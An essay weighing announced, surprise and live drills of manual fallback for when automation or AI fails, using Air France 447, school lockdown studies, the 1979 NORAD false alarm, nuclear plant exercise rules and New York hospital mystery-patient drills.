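# Announced, Surprise and Live Drills of Manual Fallback: What They Show About Working Without Automation or AI

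## What fallback drills are and how they differ

Organisations that automate work usually keep some way for people to do it when the automation fails. Airlines, hospitals and companies that run online services rehearse this in drills, but disagree about how to run them. Some tell everyone the date and the script, others tell nobody, and a few switch off the real system. The disagreement also applies to AI systems, because an outage or a decision to stop using one returns work to people who may not have done it for a while.

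The crew of Air France flight 447 had practised the failure that they met. The Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French civil aviation safety investigation authority, the captain had gone to rest and two copilots were flying at about 35,000 feet when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. One copilot took the controls and pulled the nose up abruptly. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, which means that its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds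 after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

The left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds and the right-hand one for at most 61. Air France had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, which amounts to switching off the automatic aids and holding known values of pitch and thrust. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, one copilot said they had lost the speeds, but neither copilot called for the procedure. All three pilots had practised it in a simulator, the copilot at the controls only four months earlier.

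The exercise differed from the event in several ways. Air France set it just after take-off, reasoning that crews cannot rehearse a procedure in every phase of flight and that failures near the ground are the most critical. Pilots received a briefing booklet beforehand. In the simulator, no alarm sounded and the flight computers kept the protections that normally prevent a stall. The failure over the Atlantic came in cruise, at night, without those protections, and with a series of messages on the cockpit's fault display that did not identify airspeed as the cause. The BEA thought these differences might explain why the crew did not connect the lost speeds with the procedure. It also criticised recurrent exercises in general as repetitive and familiar to crews, saying they neither developed nor tested the ability to react to the unexpected. It asked the European regulator to include surprise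 in training scenarios.

Training was one cause among several. The BEA also listed the lack of a clear cockpit display of the speed inconsistency, and the failure of everyone involved to learn from earlier incidents. Air France crews had reported nine such losses of airspeed readings in cruise between May 2008 and March 2009, and the airline found six more in its flight data after the accident. Those crews kept control, but crews had repeatedly not used the procedure, so the practised response generally seems not to have carried over to cruise.

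On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and fined each 225,000 euros, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). The trade magazine Airways reported that the court counted inadequate pilot training among the known risks the companies should have addressed sooner. Both companies said they would appeal (Newsday, 2026).

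### Degraded mode, manual fallback and drill

A service is in degraded mode when part of its usual automation is missing, slow or untrustworthy. On flight 447 the autopilot was missing, and the flight director, a pair of bars that show the pilot where to point the nose, was untrustworthy. The bars vanished and came back several times, and at one point they indicated that the pilot should climb while the aircraft was on the edge of a stall.

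Manual fallback is how people are meant to keep a service running when its automation is unavailable. For this crew, it meant flying by hand and applying the airspeed procedure. A drill is a planned run of the fallback to train people, test them, or both.

### Training people and testing them

Drills meant to teach and drills meant to test need different designs. An instructor who wants pilots to learn will explain, stop the exercise, run it again and let them fail while failure does little harm. An examiner who wants to know whether they would cope next month has to avoid most of this. The examiner scores the first attempt, allows no help and judges every crew by the same standard.

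Air France formally separated training from checking. The copilot at the controls of flight 447 had a simulator training session on 2 February 2009 and a check on 3 February, and the other two pilots' records show similar pairs of sessions on consecutive days. This order is sensible for learning, but it makes the check a weak test, because it measures a skill that has just been practised, while a real failure may come many months later.

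The BEA also found that instructors had no common standard for judging teamwork, so nobody could compare crews objectively. Under the rules, poor teamwork failed a trainee only if it led to a major technical or operational problem. State inspectors made about 80 inspections a year at an airline with 350,000 flights. Hiding the date of a test does little if people can still work out how they will be judged, and even in unscheduled inspections, crews knew what the inspector wanted to see and generally managed to show it.

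Grading a drill can also get in the way of learning, because instructors need trainees to admit to being startled or stressed in order to help them. For *Airline Pilots’ Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method* (2024), Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues interviewed ten pilots from one European airline. Some said this is hard to admit for fear of looking incompetent. The sample is small, but the point is plausible, and a pass or fail grade would hardly make the admission easier.

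An organiser can test people and then train them on the same day, by scoring an unaided first attempt before teaching and repetition. This amounts to two drills, and only the first can show how people perform without practising first.

### Three choices in designing a drill

Drill planners decide whether participants know the date, whether they know what will fail and how they should respond, and whether the failure is simulated or real. Participants know the date of an announced drill but not of a no-notice drill. A drill is scripted if the failures and expected responses are fixed and participants know them or can easily guess them. A live withdrawal means deliberately switching off a real working system, within limits, to see whether the service survives.

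| Example | Do participants know the date? | Do they know the content? | Is the failure real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital ward works on paper for an hour on a day fixed in the calendar, while the computer record keeps running | Yes | Yes | No |
| An office fire alarm goes off at a time that nobody announced | No | Yes | No |
| An airline pilot attends a simulator check in which the examiner picks the failures | Yes | In part | No |
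| An engineer switches off one working server of an online service | Sometimes | Often not | Yes |

If participants do not know the date of a drill, they cannot reread the manual the night before, and the organisation cannot put its best people on shift. If they do not know the scenario, they have to work out what is wrong before they can act. A real failure includes whatever a simulation's designers left out, and it can cause real harm.

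Simulator checks are the hardest of these to classify. One pilot interviewed by Vlaskamp and colleagues said that scenarios are sometimes known in advance, and another said that in a proficiency check "you know what to expect". A check in which pilots expect the failures is a scripted drill, even if the examiner meant them to be a surprise.

The airspeed exercise that the crew of flight 447 had flown was announced, scripted and simulated. Keeping the date secret would probably have changed little by itself, because the exercise's title, "Vol avec IAS douteuse" (flight with doubtful airspeed), identified the problem. The pilots practised responding to a loss of airspeed indications without having to recognise it first.

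### Startle, surprise and the wrong frame

Hiding a drill's date or content exposes people to startle and surprise, two reactions that aviation writers often treat as one. *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes them. Startle is a fast bodily reaction to a sudden, intense or threatening stimulus, in which the eyelids close, face and neck muscles contract, the heart speeds up and the person stops what they were doing. Surprise is a mental mismatch between what a person expected and what is happening, and it tends to last longer.

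Startle and surprise can each occur alone. Someone who watches a pin approach a balloon expects the bang and flinches anyway. A fault that develops slowly, or automation that quietly does something other than what the pilot thought it would, can surprise without any jolt. Even a violent event need not startle. Flight Safety Australia quoted the blog of Richard de Crespigny, captain of Qantas flight 32, who reported no startle effect on the flight deck when an engine of the Airbus A380 broke apart in 2010. This is one person's recollection, but it is consistent with his description of the crew deliberately doing nothing at first.

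Sources differ on how to separate startle from surprise. SKYbrary's *Startle Reflex*, an entry in an online aviation safety reference, follows an American Psychological Association definition that requires the stimulus to be both unexpected and intense, so startle could hardly happen without surprise. The entry describes surprise as common and startle as extremely rare, and lists flight 447 as a startle case. It also says there is no documented case of both pilots showing a similar startle at once, whereas the BEA described a startle effect on both copilots. The flight recorders captured voices and control movements but not pulse rates, so the evidence can hardly settle which account is right.

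Startle could explain only the first few seconds of the pilot's response. The BEA found it fairly easy to understand why he first pulled sharply on the stick, but much harder to understand why he kept pulling.

The idea of a frame helps explain the persistence. A frame is the mental picture of a situation that directs a person's attention and choice of action. According to Landman and colleagues, people interpret new information through whichever frame is active, and may have to switch frames when the two conflict. Switching takes effort and reasoning, which stress impairs, and a person who does not manage it may end up confused or adopt a new frame that is also wrong. Procedures are tied to frames, so a pilot who knows the remedy for a stall may be unable to use it because he does not think he is in one.

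The crew of flight 447 may have mistaken the stall for overspeed. The BEA offered this only as a possibility, but several details fit. The fault display gave a maximum speed but no minimum. The aircraft was shaking, which pilots' theory courses associated with both overspeed and stalling, although on the A330 it occurs only on the approach to a stall. Fifty-one seconds after the continuous stall warning began, the pilot said he had the impression they had speed. He pulled the thrust back to idle and then tried to extend the speedbrakes. Both actions are reasonable against overspeed, as is raising the nose, but recovering from a stall requires lowering the nose.

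The design of the stall warning made the mistake harder to correct. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers discarded the readings that drive the warning, and it stopped. Lowering the nose was the right action, but it could make the readings valid again and bring the warning back. At least twice, the pilot reacted to the warning by wrongly pulling up, after which it stopped again.

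In a scripted drill, participants know what the problem is before they start, so they practise only the response. That practice still matters, because people cannot recall a procedure they never learned. But Landman and colleagues found that pilots had more trouble following a stall-recovery procedure when the stall was unexpected, so good performance in a scripted drill may overstate how well people will do when they have to recognise the problem themselves. A no-notice fire drill does not test recognition either, because people can be startled by a loud alarm and still know what to do.

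Four views of how to run drills start from these differences:

- Supporters of announced and scripted drills hold that people learn a fallback best by rehearsing known steps at a time when mistakes do no harm.
- Those who favour drills without notice argue that only an unexpected date shows how the fallback works with whoever happens to be on shift.
- A compromise, the announced session with hidden content, rests on the claim that people may know the date so long as they have to diagnose the failure themselves.
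- The case for live withdrawal is that a simulation contains only the dependencies its designers thought of, and switching off the real system uncovers the rest.

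## The case for announced and scripted drills

Supporters of announced and scripted drills argue that it makes sense to test people on a procedure only after they have learned it. If a nurse has never filled in a paper drug chart, a surprise drill without the computer will show that she cannot do it, which her manager could have learned by asking her. Supporters therefore say an organisation should teach the steps of its fallback, rehearse them on a known date against a known failure, and then test people. They also argue that fixed scenarios let examiners compare people fairly and over time, that a known date lets everyone attend, that patients, passengers and customers stay out of the exercise, and that staff are more likely to accept the results.

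Some of the most detailed measurements of how people learn a drill come from American schools, where classes practise for an armed attacker. *School Active Shooter Drills* (2025), a report from the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, reviews about two dozen studies of how pupils and staff respond to them.

### Learning the steps first

In a school lockdown, a class locks the door, turns off the lights, moves out of sight and ignores anyone who knocks. Dickson and Vargo (2017) taught a lockdown procedure to 32 kindergartners in Texas. Before any teaching, the children completed none of the steps correctly. They needed five to seven training sessions to get about 80% of the steps right, and they stayed at that level in three more drills over roughly a week.

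Schildkraut and colleagues followed a large school district in New York State for longer. Before training, 27.7% of classrooms carried out all four steps. This rose to 54.4% after one session and 81.1% by the fourth drill after training, then stayed near 80% for the remaining five drills, which ran into the fourth year. A surprise drill held before the training would mostly have shown that classes did not know the procedure.

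Rehearsal without teaching seems to do less. In another study by the same team, pupils felt no better prepared after the usual kind of drill, but felt better prepared after formal training followed by a second drill. That study measured how prepared pupils felt, which may differ from what they could do.

These findings support teaching first, but the evidence has limits. A single research team in central New York produced more than a third of the studies the committee found. Classes in the four-year study also kept drilling, so the results show that skill lasts with regular practice and no new lessons. This leaves open how much skill survives a long gap in practice, which is usual for a fallback that people rarely use.

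The committee also argued that adults and children learn poorly under excessive stress. This is a good reason to keep the first lessons calm, but it is weaker evidence that a moderate surprise would harm people who already know the steps.

### Comparing people fairly and getting them all there

Observers in New York scored the same four actions for four years, so the district could tell that classes were improving and where they still failed. Staying out of sight was the hardest action. After the first training, 71.3% of classrooms managed it, compared with about 85% or more for each of the others. If the scenario had changed every time, a lower score could have meant either worse preparation or a harder drill.

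The same reasoning applies to individuals. If one pilot gets a straightforward engine fire in a check and another gets a confusing sensor fault, their scores are not comparable. A pilot who fails the harder check can fairly complain, especially if a licence depends on it. A fixed check removes that complaint, which is probably the best reason to think staff accept its results more readily. The argument is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about fairness, not measurements of staff acceptance.

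Evacuation drills lack a common standard. In *The Future of Evacuation Drills*, Gwynne, Amos and colleagues (2020) reviewed the research and held workshops with 30 experts from five countries. They reported that regulators set different requirements and that organisations under the same regulator apply them with varying rigour. They knew of no documented attempt to establish whether drill results are reliable over time.

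Workshop participants also pointed out that a drill can succeed by accident. People may reach the assembly point within the time limit without taking the shortest or safest route, and an observer who only timed them would pass them. Repeating a check exactly makes its scores comparable, but it still doesn't test anything the check leaves out. The airspeed exercise that the crew of flight 447 flew would also have produced comparable scores, but it didn't require them to recognise the problem.

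Announcing a drill can also improve attendance. *How to Prepare for Drills*, an article in the trade magazine *Security Management*, lists as one advantage of an announced exercise that the organiser can make sure important people are present. Lee Clarke, a sociologist at Rutgers University, told the magazine that gathering everyone beforehand also builds trust between them. Gwynne and colleagues noted that evacuation drills often exclude staff whose work cannot stop and people with medical conditions. When the date is announced, a manager can arrange cover for those staff and plan help for people with medical conditions.

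Advance notice lets schools adapt drills to pupils' needs, but it doesn't ensure that they do. In a 2023 survey of 1,020 American teachers, cited by the National Academies, between 12% and 26% thought their school's drills were designed for pupils with disabilities, emotional difficulties or past trauma, depending on the group.

### Drills that people take for real events

In early April 2025, Snowflake High School in Arizona held a lockdown drill without telling pupils, parents or some staff. The loudspeaker announcement said that this was not a drill and that police were on their way. Some pupils texted their parents that there was a gunman on campus. The local police chief said the idea came from a drill in late 2024 that he felt pupils had not taken seriously.

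In *How Realistic Should Active Shooter Drills Be?*, Dirks (2025), an editor at a security magazine, sympathised with the chief's frustration but thought the drill probably went too far and reduced trust between the school, the community and the police. He expected pupils to take later drills more seriously, but his article is an opinion piece that draws on a local television report and gives no evidence either way.

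The National Academies committee recommended that states ban deception and intense, realistic simulations in school drills. Where states do not act, it wants school districts to impose the ban themselves and to announce every drill to pupils, staff and parents beforehand.

The studies behind this recommendation measured how prepared, safe, afraid or anxious people felt, and in a few cases what they said they did afterwards, such as avoiding school. The results are mixed:

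- Zhe and Nickerson (2007) ran the only study with a control group. They assigned 74 pupils at random either to a 30-minute session of training and drill or to a control group, and found no difference in anxiety or in how safe the pupils felt. With so few pupils, they could have detected only a fairly large effect.
- Schildkraut and colleagues surveyed thousands of pupils before and after drills. Pupils generally felt better prepared, but in three of four studies they felt less safe. The surveys were anonymous, so the researchers could not match each pupil's answers before and after.
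- ElSherief and colleagues (2021) collected more than 27 million Twitter posts linked to 114 schools. In the 90 days after a drill, words associated with depression rose by 39% and words associated with stress and anxiety by 42%. Members of a gun violence advocacy group had identified the schools, and the researchers could not separate posts by pupils from posts by parents, activists or others.
- Riggs and colleagues (2023) surveyed 108 young people and their caregivers at one emergency department. About a third of the young people reported more anxiety and depression after drills. Those who felt anxious about drills were also more likely to report having been through an unannounced one.

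Only the last of these is direct evidence about advance notice, and it is weak because the young people were recalling up to two years of drills, and anxious people may remember an unannounced drill better. Across the research, the committee estimated that between 10% and 65% of pupils had negative reactions, a range too wide to guide a planner.

The committee knew of no study that compared different types of school drill or tested the effect of realistic elements such as blank gunfire. Its advice on these practices is based on professional consensus and on research into child development and learning. It did not examine whether drills save lives, which was outside its task. A planner can therefore conclude from its work that deceiving pupils probably harms some of them, but cannot tell how much preparedness a school loses by telling pupils the truth about a drill.

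School drills involve children and the threat of violence, which limits how far their lessons apply to fallback drills. The committee regards schools as fundamentally different from hospitals and other workplaces, partly because the law requires children to attend. A fallback drill asks adults to write on paper or fly by hand, without imagining an attack, so there is little reason to expect the same level of distress.

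Two narrower points do carry over. People who believe a drill is real will act on that belief, and they may involve others the organiser never considered, as the pupils in Arizona did by texting their parents. Deception also makes later announcements less credible. A fifth-grader quoted by the National Academies said of the loudspeaker's assurance that it was only a drill, "they might be lying just to make sure you're not going to panic".

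Both points concern lying about whether an event is real. An organiser can keep a drill's date secret and still say "this is a drill" when it starts. The school evidence therefore supports honesty during a drill more strongly than it supports announcing the date weeks ahead.

### The false missile warning of 1979

Simulated events can also reach people who are not taking part in a drill. On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for missile attacks on the United States and Canada, falsely reported a large Soviet attack. According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, data from a test scenario had inadvertently entered the live warning computers.

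The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which accompanies a set of declassified documents, reports that the false attack appeared on screens at NORAD, at the headquarters of the US bomber and missile forces, and at the Pentagon's command centre. Ten fighter aircraft took off. The airborne command post from which the president would direct a nuclear war also took off, without the president on board.

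Robert Gates, who served on the National Security Council staff and later became defence secretary, recounted what Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, had told him. Brzezinski learned by telephone that 250 missiles were on their way, and then that the number was 2,200. A minute before he meant to call Carter, a third call informed him that other warning systems showed no launches. A diplomatic account from the time, cited in Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*, is calmer than this second-hand recollection. According to that account, built-in checks exposed the warning as false in under six minutes, and the aircraft that took off carried no nuclear weapons.

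Newspapers reported that a technician had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls that a distortion, because engineers were testing the computers with software that simulated an attack, and its output somehow reached the regular warning display. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote after months of tests that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD then set up a separate $16 million test site so that engineers no longer had to test on the live system.

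This case supports announced drills less than it may seem to. Nobody had planned a surprise exercise, and the officers who saw the warning were not being tested. Advance notice might have made them doubt the screens sooner, but only if it had reached every command post that received the data. As a safeguard, NORAD separated simulation from live operation, which an organiser can do whether or not participants know the date of a drill.

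The same mistake could happen in a fallback drill, usually with smaller consequences. A made-up patient could stay in the real record after a hospital exercise, or a mock outage notice could go to real customers. An article in Eurasia Review describes a newer, hypothetical version in which one AI assistant summarises a fictional report but omits the label "exercise", and another assistant treats the summary as fact.

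### Why some practitioners refuse no-notice drills in hospitals

The argument about protecting the public is clearest in hospitals, because patients cannot agree to take part in a drill and many could not leave if they wanted to. Security Management described an exercise at a Nevada hospital in which an off-duty police officer burst into the intensive care unit brandishing a gun. He told the people near him that it was a drill, but nurses, patients and families said nobody had warned them. The hospital's spokesman conceded it should have given more notice.

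Tzviel Blankchtein, who trains police officers in defensive tactics, told the magazine that he does not run unannounced drills in hospitals because they are public places full of people who may misunderstand what is happening and panic. Clarke asked readers to imagine someone making a mistake during an operation because they were agitated by the thought of a gunman. The magazine also pointed to the risk of lawsuits, citing a pharmacy technician in New Jersey who was suing her employers over an unannounced drill with a masked gunman.

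Blankchtein agreed that telling people about a drill in advance means an organiser cannot test their true response. He still refuses to run surprise drills in a hospital because he judges that the information is not worth the risk. He bases this on experience, not on a comparison of hospitals that ran both kinds of drill.

A computer outage drill causes little of the panic that a gunman drill can, but Clarke's concern about distraction still applies. Staff who have to find paper forms have less attention for patients, and a delayed or wrong dose does real harm even when everyone knows the outage is simulated. An organiser can reduce this risk by choosing a quiet hour or leaving the electronic record running in the background, and both are easier to arrange when the ward's managers know the date.

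Some organisations compromise by telling staff that a drill will happen within a certain period, without giving the day or the content. Staff can then raise concerns about a pending operation or a vulnerable patient beforehand. Experts told Gwynne and colleagues that information given only to some people, such as fire marshals, is hard to keep from spreading, so an organiser who keeps the date secret should expect some staff to find out.

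### What evacuation drills teach

Evacuation drills should be a good test of whether announced and scripted drills teach lasting skills, because workplaces have run them for decades with simple instructions that rarely change. Gwynne and colleagues found "limited evidence for sustained training benefits" and described the effect of drills on how people perform in evacuations as poorly understood.

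There is little evidence of what people learn from drills, partly because few organisations look for it. Many treat the drill as an inconvenience and record little beyond the final evacuation time. To find out what people had learned, an organiser would have to compare those who had drilled with similar people who had not. Gwynne and colleagues called for such studies, modelled on medical research. They also argued that using one drill for both training and assessment takes considerable extra effort, such as arranging observers to record performance and holding a debriefing to teach from it.

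The review's limited evidence of benefit doesn't show that drills have no benefit, but it does weaken the claim that announced drills are justified because they teach people well. It doesn't support surprise drills either, because the finding applies to announced, unannounced and partly announced drills alike.

Frequent drills may even do harm, because people who hear the alarm many times may come to assume that it means another drill. The review calls this the "cry wolf" effect. Supporters of announced drills can argue that if an organisation announces every drill, staff know that an unannounced alarm is real. That stops being true as soon as the organisation holds one secret drill. I know of no comparison of alarm responses under the two policies, so the argument is reasonable but, as far as I know, untested.

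### Learning the script or learning the skill

The main objection to scripted drills is that people learn the script instead of the skill, as the crew of flight 447 may have done with the airspeed procedure. Critics also say that these drills become rituals over time.

Supporters of scripted drills reply that a script is a first stage. Learner drivers can start in a car park even though it doesn't prepare them for an icy road at night. On this view, Air France's mistake was to stop after the first stage instead of moving on to harder drills. The National Academies committee recommended a similar order for schools, in which pupils discuss a procedure and understand its purpose before they physically rehearse it.

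The New York results also suggest when the first stage might end. Classrooms stopped improving after roughly four to seven drills, with about one in five still missing at least one step. Once an organisation's scores level off like this, it gains little from repeating the same script and could spend the time on a harder exercise or on the people who still make mistakes. One school district is weak evidence for any particular number of drills, but an organisation that scores every drill the same way can look for its own plateau.

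The school studies show that people need to learn a procedure before they can carry it out reliably. The reply also claims that scripted practice then helps them when a failure departs from the script, but there is not much evidence for this. Such practice might give them a base to adapt from, or it might teach them to wait for a familiar cue, in which case the first stage would have to include some variation from early on. The school studies cannot settle this, because observers scored the same four actions that classes had practised, and no class had to decide whether locking the door was the right response.

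## The case for drills without notice

Supporters of no-notice drills can accept that people should learn a procedure before being tested on it. They object to organisations repeating the announced drill for years afterwards and taking each good result as evidence that the fallback works. They argue that the drill gradually becomes a ritual that everyone knows how to complete and that gives little information about a real failure. They keep the date secret to interrupt that process.

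### How an announced drill becomes a ritual

Suppose a hospital rehearses the loss of its electronic health record, which holds patients' notes, orders and drug charts. The emergency planner tells the wards that the drill will be on a Tuesday morning. The charge nurse wants it to go smoothly, so she puts her most experienced nurses on that shift, including two who remember paper charts. On Monday someone refills the drawer of paper forms, tests the emergency phone and prints a fresh list of patients.

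The planner reuses last year's scenario because it is already written. The observers work for the same hospital, and a failure would bring them extra work and an awkward conversation with the ward. They pass the ward and report to the hospital's board that staff are ready for a computer outage.

Each decision in this example is honest and reasonable taken alone, but each also removes something that could go wrong in a real outage. At three in the morning in August, the ward might have two agency nurses, an empty forms drawer and an outdated phone list. The drill gave the hospital no chance to find this out. Because the report leaves out the preparations, the board cannot tell whether the ward was already able to cope or had got ready for the drill. The good result then becomes a reason to run the same drill next year.

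This sequence is a reconstruction, but evidence supports several of its steps. Advance notice lets organisers choose who attends, as *Security Management* noted with approval, and Air France crews knew what their inspectors wanted to see. Some of the best evidence on repeated scenarios comes from American nuclear power plants.

### Fantasy documents

The sociologist Lee Clarke made a related argument about plans. On the University of Chicago Press blog, he recalled a research trip to Valdez, Alaska, where the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline ends. He discovered that the town had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. He later told a former oil industry worker that the plans "read like fantasy documents".

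The phrase became the central idea of Clarke's *Mission Improbable* (1999). A fantasy document, or symbolic plan, promises more than officials, experts and organisations can deliver. Clarke studied plans to rebuild society after a nuclear war, evacuate huge numbers of people after a reactor meltdown, and clean up enormous oil spills. According to the publisher's abstract, such plans are "fundamentally rhetorical" and have no chance of working, but they serve organisations and the public as "symbols of control, order, and stability". Clarke writes on his website that these fantasies matter because people present them as real promises.

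Reviewing the book for a management journal, Guillén (2001) summarised its theme as unrealistic planning that reassures an organisation's constituencies. The planners may be reassuring themselves as well. In an article on the abandoned Shoreham nuclear power station, Clarke and Perrow argued that organisations use plans to justify increasingly complex systems to themselves and to others. The planners had little or no experience of the events they were planning for, which Clarke and Perrow thought helped explain why such organisations do not learn. On this account, the hospital board that reads the favourable drill report sincerely believes it.

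Reports written after a disaster can have the same weakness. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, argued that officials often produce "lessons learned" documents to prove that they have done something, and that it is hard to test whether anyone learned anything. A drill report that lists improvements has this problem unless somebody later checks them.

A drill could expose a fantasy document, but organisers can also stage it to fit the plan. *The myth of preparedness*, an essay in the British journal *Radical Philosophy*, treats preparedness as a rite in which people suppress the possible consequences of an unexpected event. The players act out a future whose outcome is already fixed, so nothing they do makes a difference. The essay is abstract, but the nuclear exercises described below match its description almost literally.

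Clarke's argument applies only partly to manual fallback. He wrote about catastrophes that nobody had handled before, whereas hospitals sometimes work on paper and pilots sometimes fly by hand. Organisations can therefore test a fallback plan, and there is no reason to assume it must fail. His argument does explain why an organisation might accept a plan or a drill because it is comforting. It doesn't show that drills should be secret, and Clarke himself saw advantages in announcing them. Even if he is right about plans, it may follow only that drills must be hard enough for participants to fail.

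### Nuclear emergency exercises

In *Enhancements to Emergency Preparedness Regulations* (2011), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear power plants, frankly described how its own exercises had become predictable. Every two years, a plant must hold an exercise in which staff decide how serious a simulated accident is, notify the authorities and recommend how to protect the public. The Commission inspects the plant's response, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) evaluates state and local authorities.

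After many such exercises, the plants understood what both agencies expected. They designed scenarios with state and local officials so that every key function would come up in a form that was easy to evaluate. The Commission found that almost all of these scenarios shared four features:

- Responders could not stop the accident before it released radioactive material.
- The release came after the plant had declared a General Emergency, the highest of four emergency levels.
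- The emergency climbed through the levels in order.
- The release ended before the exercise did.

The Commission considered the timing improbable and the usual type of containment failure unlikely. The evaluators' wish to see everything in one exercise had, in effect, determined the scenario.

In a 2012 statement disputing press coverage of its new rule, *NRC Publicly Improved Emergency Preparedness Rule*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported that plant staff and officials had become used to exercise scenarios that required evacuation and were making decisions long before the available information supported them. In a real accident, this could expose people to road accidents during an unnecessary evacuation. The Commission gave no figures for how often this happened and was defending its own rule, but it was also admitting a weakness in its earlier exercises.

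The crew of flight 447 apparently failed to connect a real event with the exercise they had practised. The nuclear responders made the opposite mistake and treated an accident as if it would end the way their exercises had, when it might have gone differently. Both groups had learned a procedure tied to particular circumstances.

The exercises also did not prevent some errors in real events. Between 2000 and 2009, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission identified 13 situations in which a plant declared an emergency late or not at all. There is no basis for blaming the exercises for these delays, but the industry was sometimes slow to declare an emergency it did not expect, even though staff acted quickly in exercises, where they knew one was coming.

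The 2011 rule requires plants to use scenarios that provide "reasonable assurance that anticipatory responses will not result from preconditioning of participants". Preconditioning here means that participants have learned from past exercises what will happen next, and an anticipatory response is one they make because they expect it. In each eight-year cycle, a plant must vary its exercises so that staff have to respond to:

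- an attack on the plant;
- an accident with no release, or with a release too small to require protecting the public;
- an emergency that begins at one of the two highest levels or rises to it quickly;
- a situation that requires the plant's special strategies for limiting damage to the reactor and the spent fuel pool;
- a situation in which outside help has to work together with the plant's own staff.

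The requirements for small releases and rapid escalation contradict the old script. The Commission considered leaving the changes to voluntary programmes, but decided that it could not then ensure they would be permanent or consistent across plants.

*Exercise Evaluation* (2012), the Commission's instructions to its inspectors, turns the principle into checks. Inspectors compare each scenario with those of the previous two years. A new exercise may share no more than one emergency trigger with the last exercise or with any practice for the current one. The opening conditions should not give obvious clues about what will fail, and participants should as far as possible have to "earn" information by looking for it. Over time, the plant must also include all its emergency teams and show that it can staff its emergency centres between 6 p.m. and 4 a.m., both of which make it harder to rely on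 the best shift.

The rule does not keep the exercise date secret. Plants submit their scenarios at least 60 days ahead, and inspectors send any comments at least 30 days ahead. People who take part in a practice exercise may also take part in the evaluated one if the details differ enough. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts that some of them may guess that an attack is coming. Plants must also cover five required elements in four exercises over eight years, so someone who knows a plant's record could sometimes work out which elements remain.

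The rule therefore supports part of the case against announced drills. A regulator with long experience concluded that repeated scenarios had trained people to anticipate what would happen, and it changed the content of the drills. It evidently did not think it needed to keep the date secret, which would be hard when an exercise involves a power plant, a state government and several counties.

It is less clear whether the rule worked. In a procedure issued in July, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) still requires inspectors to determine whether plants met the exercise requirements. In another version of its guidance on reviewing scenarios, the commission accepts that plants will reuse some emergency triggers, and asks inspectors to note whether plants repeat entire scenarios and, if so, how they control the information. Inspectors still check for repetition, but this does not establish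 that responders now wait for evidence before they recommend an evacuation. Comparing when responders made that decision before and after 2011 would help to settle the question, but no such comparison appears to be public.

### Mystery patients in New York

Some organisers hide both the date and the content of a drill. Between December 2015 and May 2016, New York City's health department sent actors into hospital emergency departments to see whether staff would recognise a dangerous infection. *Assessment of Hospital Emergency Department Response to Potentially Infectious Diseases* (Foote, Styles and Quinn, 2017) reports the results of 95 such drills at 49 of the 50 hospitals the department had invited.

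Each actor walked in like any other patient and reported a recent fever. Some described respiratory symptoms after a trip to the Middle East, which suggested Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a severe viral disease. Others had been to Europe and wore a make-up rash that looked like measles. They gave these details when staff prompted them. Under city guidance issued in October 2014, staff were supposed to give such patients a mask and move them to an isolation room.

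Up to two employees at each hospital knew about the visit and helped to arrange it. An evaluator entered with one of them, separately from the patient, and recorded what happened on a standard form. The drill ended after a clinician first examined the patient, and the organisers then debriefed everyone involved. A hospital passed if staff masked and isolated the patient. It failed if the patient waited more than 30 minutes without triage, the first assessment of how urgent a case is.

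| | Measles | MERS | All drills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of drills | 53 | 42 | 95 |
| Passed | 74% | 83% | 78% |
| Median time from entry to mask | 1 minute | 2 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Median time from entry to isolation | 8 minutes | 11 minutes | 8.5 minutes |

The difference in pass rates between the two diseases could easily be chance. The spread of times is more informative. The longest wait for a mask was 47 minutes, and the longest wait for isolation was 57 minutes. A real patient could have been infecting people in the waiting room for most of an hour.

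Staff masked and isolated the patient in 88% of the 81 drills where they asked about recent travel, but in only 21% of the 14 drills where they did not ask. Some staff who heard about a trip to Europe were unsure whether it counted as a risk. Only 36% of staff cleaned their hands, and in about a quarter of the drills that reached isolation, staff entered the room without the recommended protective equipment.

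Staff got no alert that an infectious patient had arrived, so the drills tested whether they would recognise the problem as well as whether they knew how to respond. If the drills had been announced, staff might all have asked about travel, and the health department would have missed its most useful finding. This is a guess, because Foote and colleagues had no announced drills for comparison.

The results also suggest that failing a single drill is weak evidence that a hospital is worse than others. Hospitals had about two drills each, and 19 of the 49 (39%) failed at least one. Foote and colleagues concluded that hospitals varied in their ability to identify these patients. But if every hospital had the same 78% chance of passing each drill, about 39% of those drilled twice would fail at least once by chance. The 21 failures were also spread across 19 hospitals, so at most two hospitals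 failed more than once. The pass rates therefore give almost no reason to think that some hospitals were reliably worse than others. The results may have depended on who was at the desk that day.

If a drill's outcome depends on who is on shift, it is hard to rank hospitals by their results, but the dependence fits the argument for no-notice drills. An organiser who always tests the best shift will get a misleading answer, and so will one who runs only one surprise drill.

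It is also hard to tell whether the programme taught anything. The health department had run similar drills for Ebola in 2014 and 2015, according to the publications on its *Infectious Disease Readiness* page, and the median time to isolation then was nine minutes. The later figure of 8.5 minutes is almost the same. Because the diseases differed, however, we can't conclude that hospitals had failed to improve. Foote and colleagues used their results to set targets of one minute for the mask and ten for isolation, which would make later drills easier to compare.

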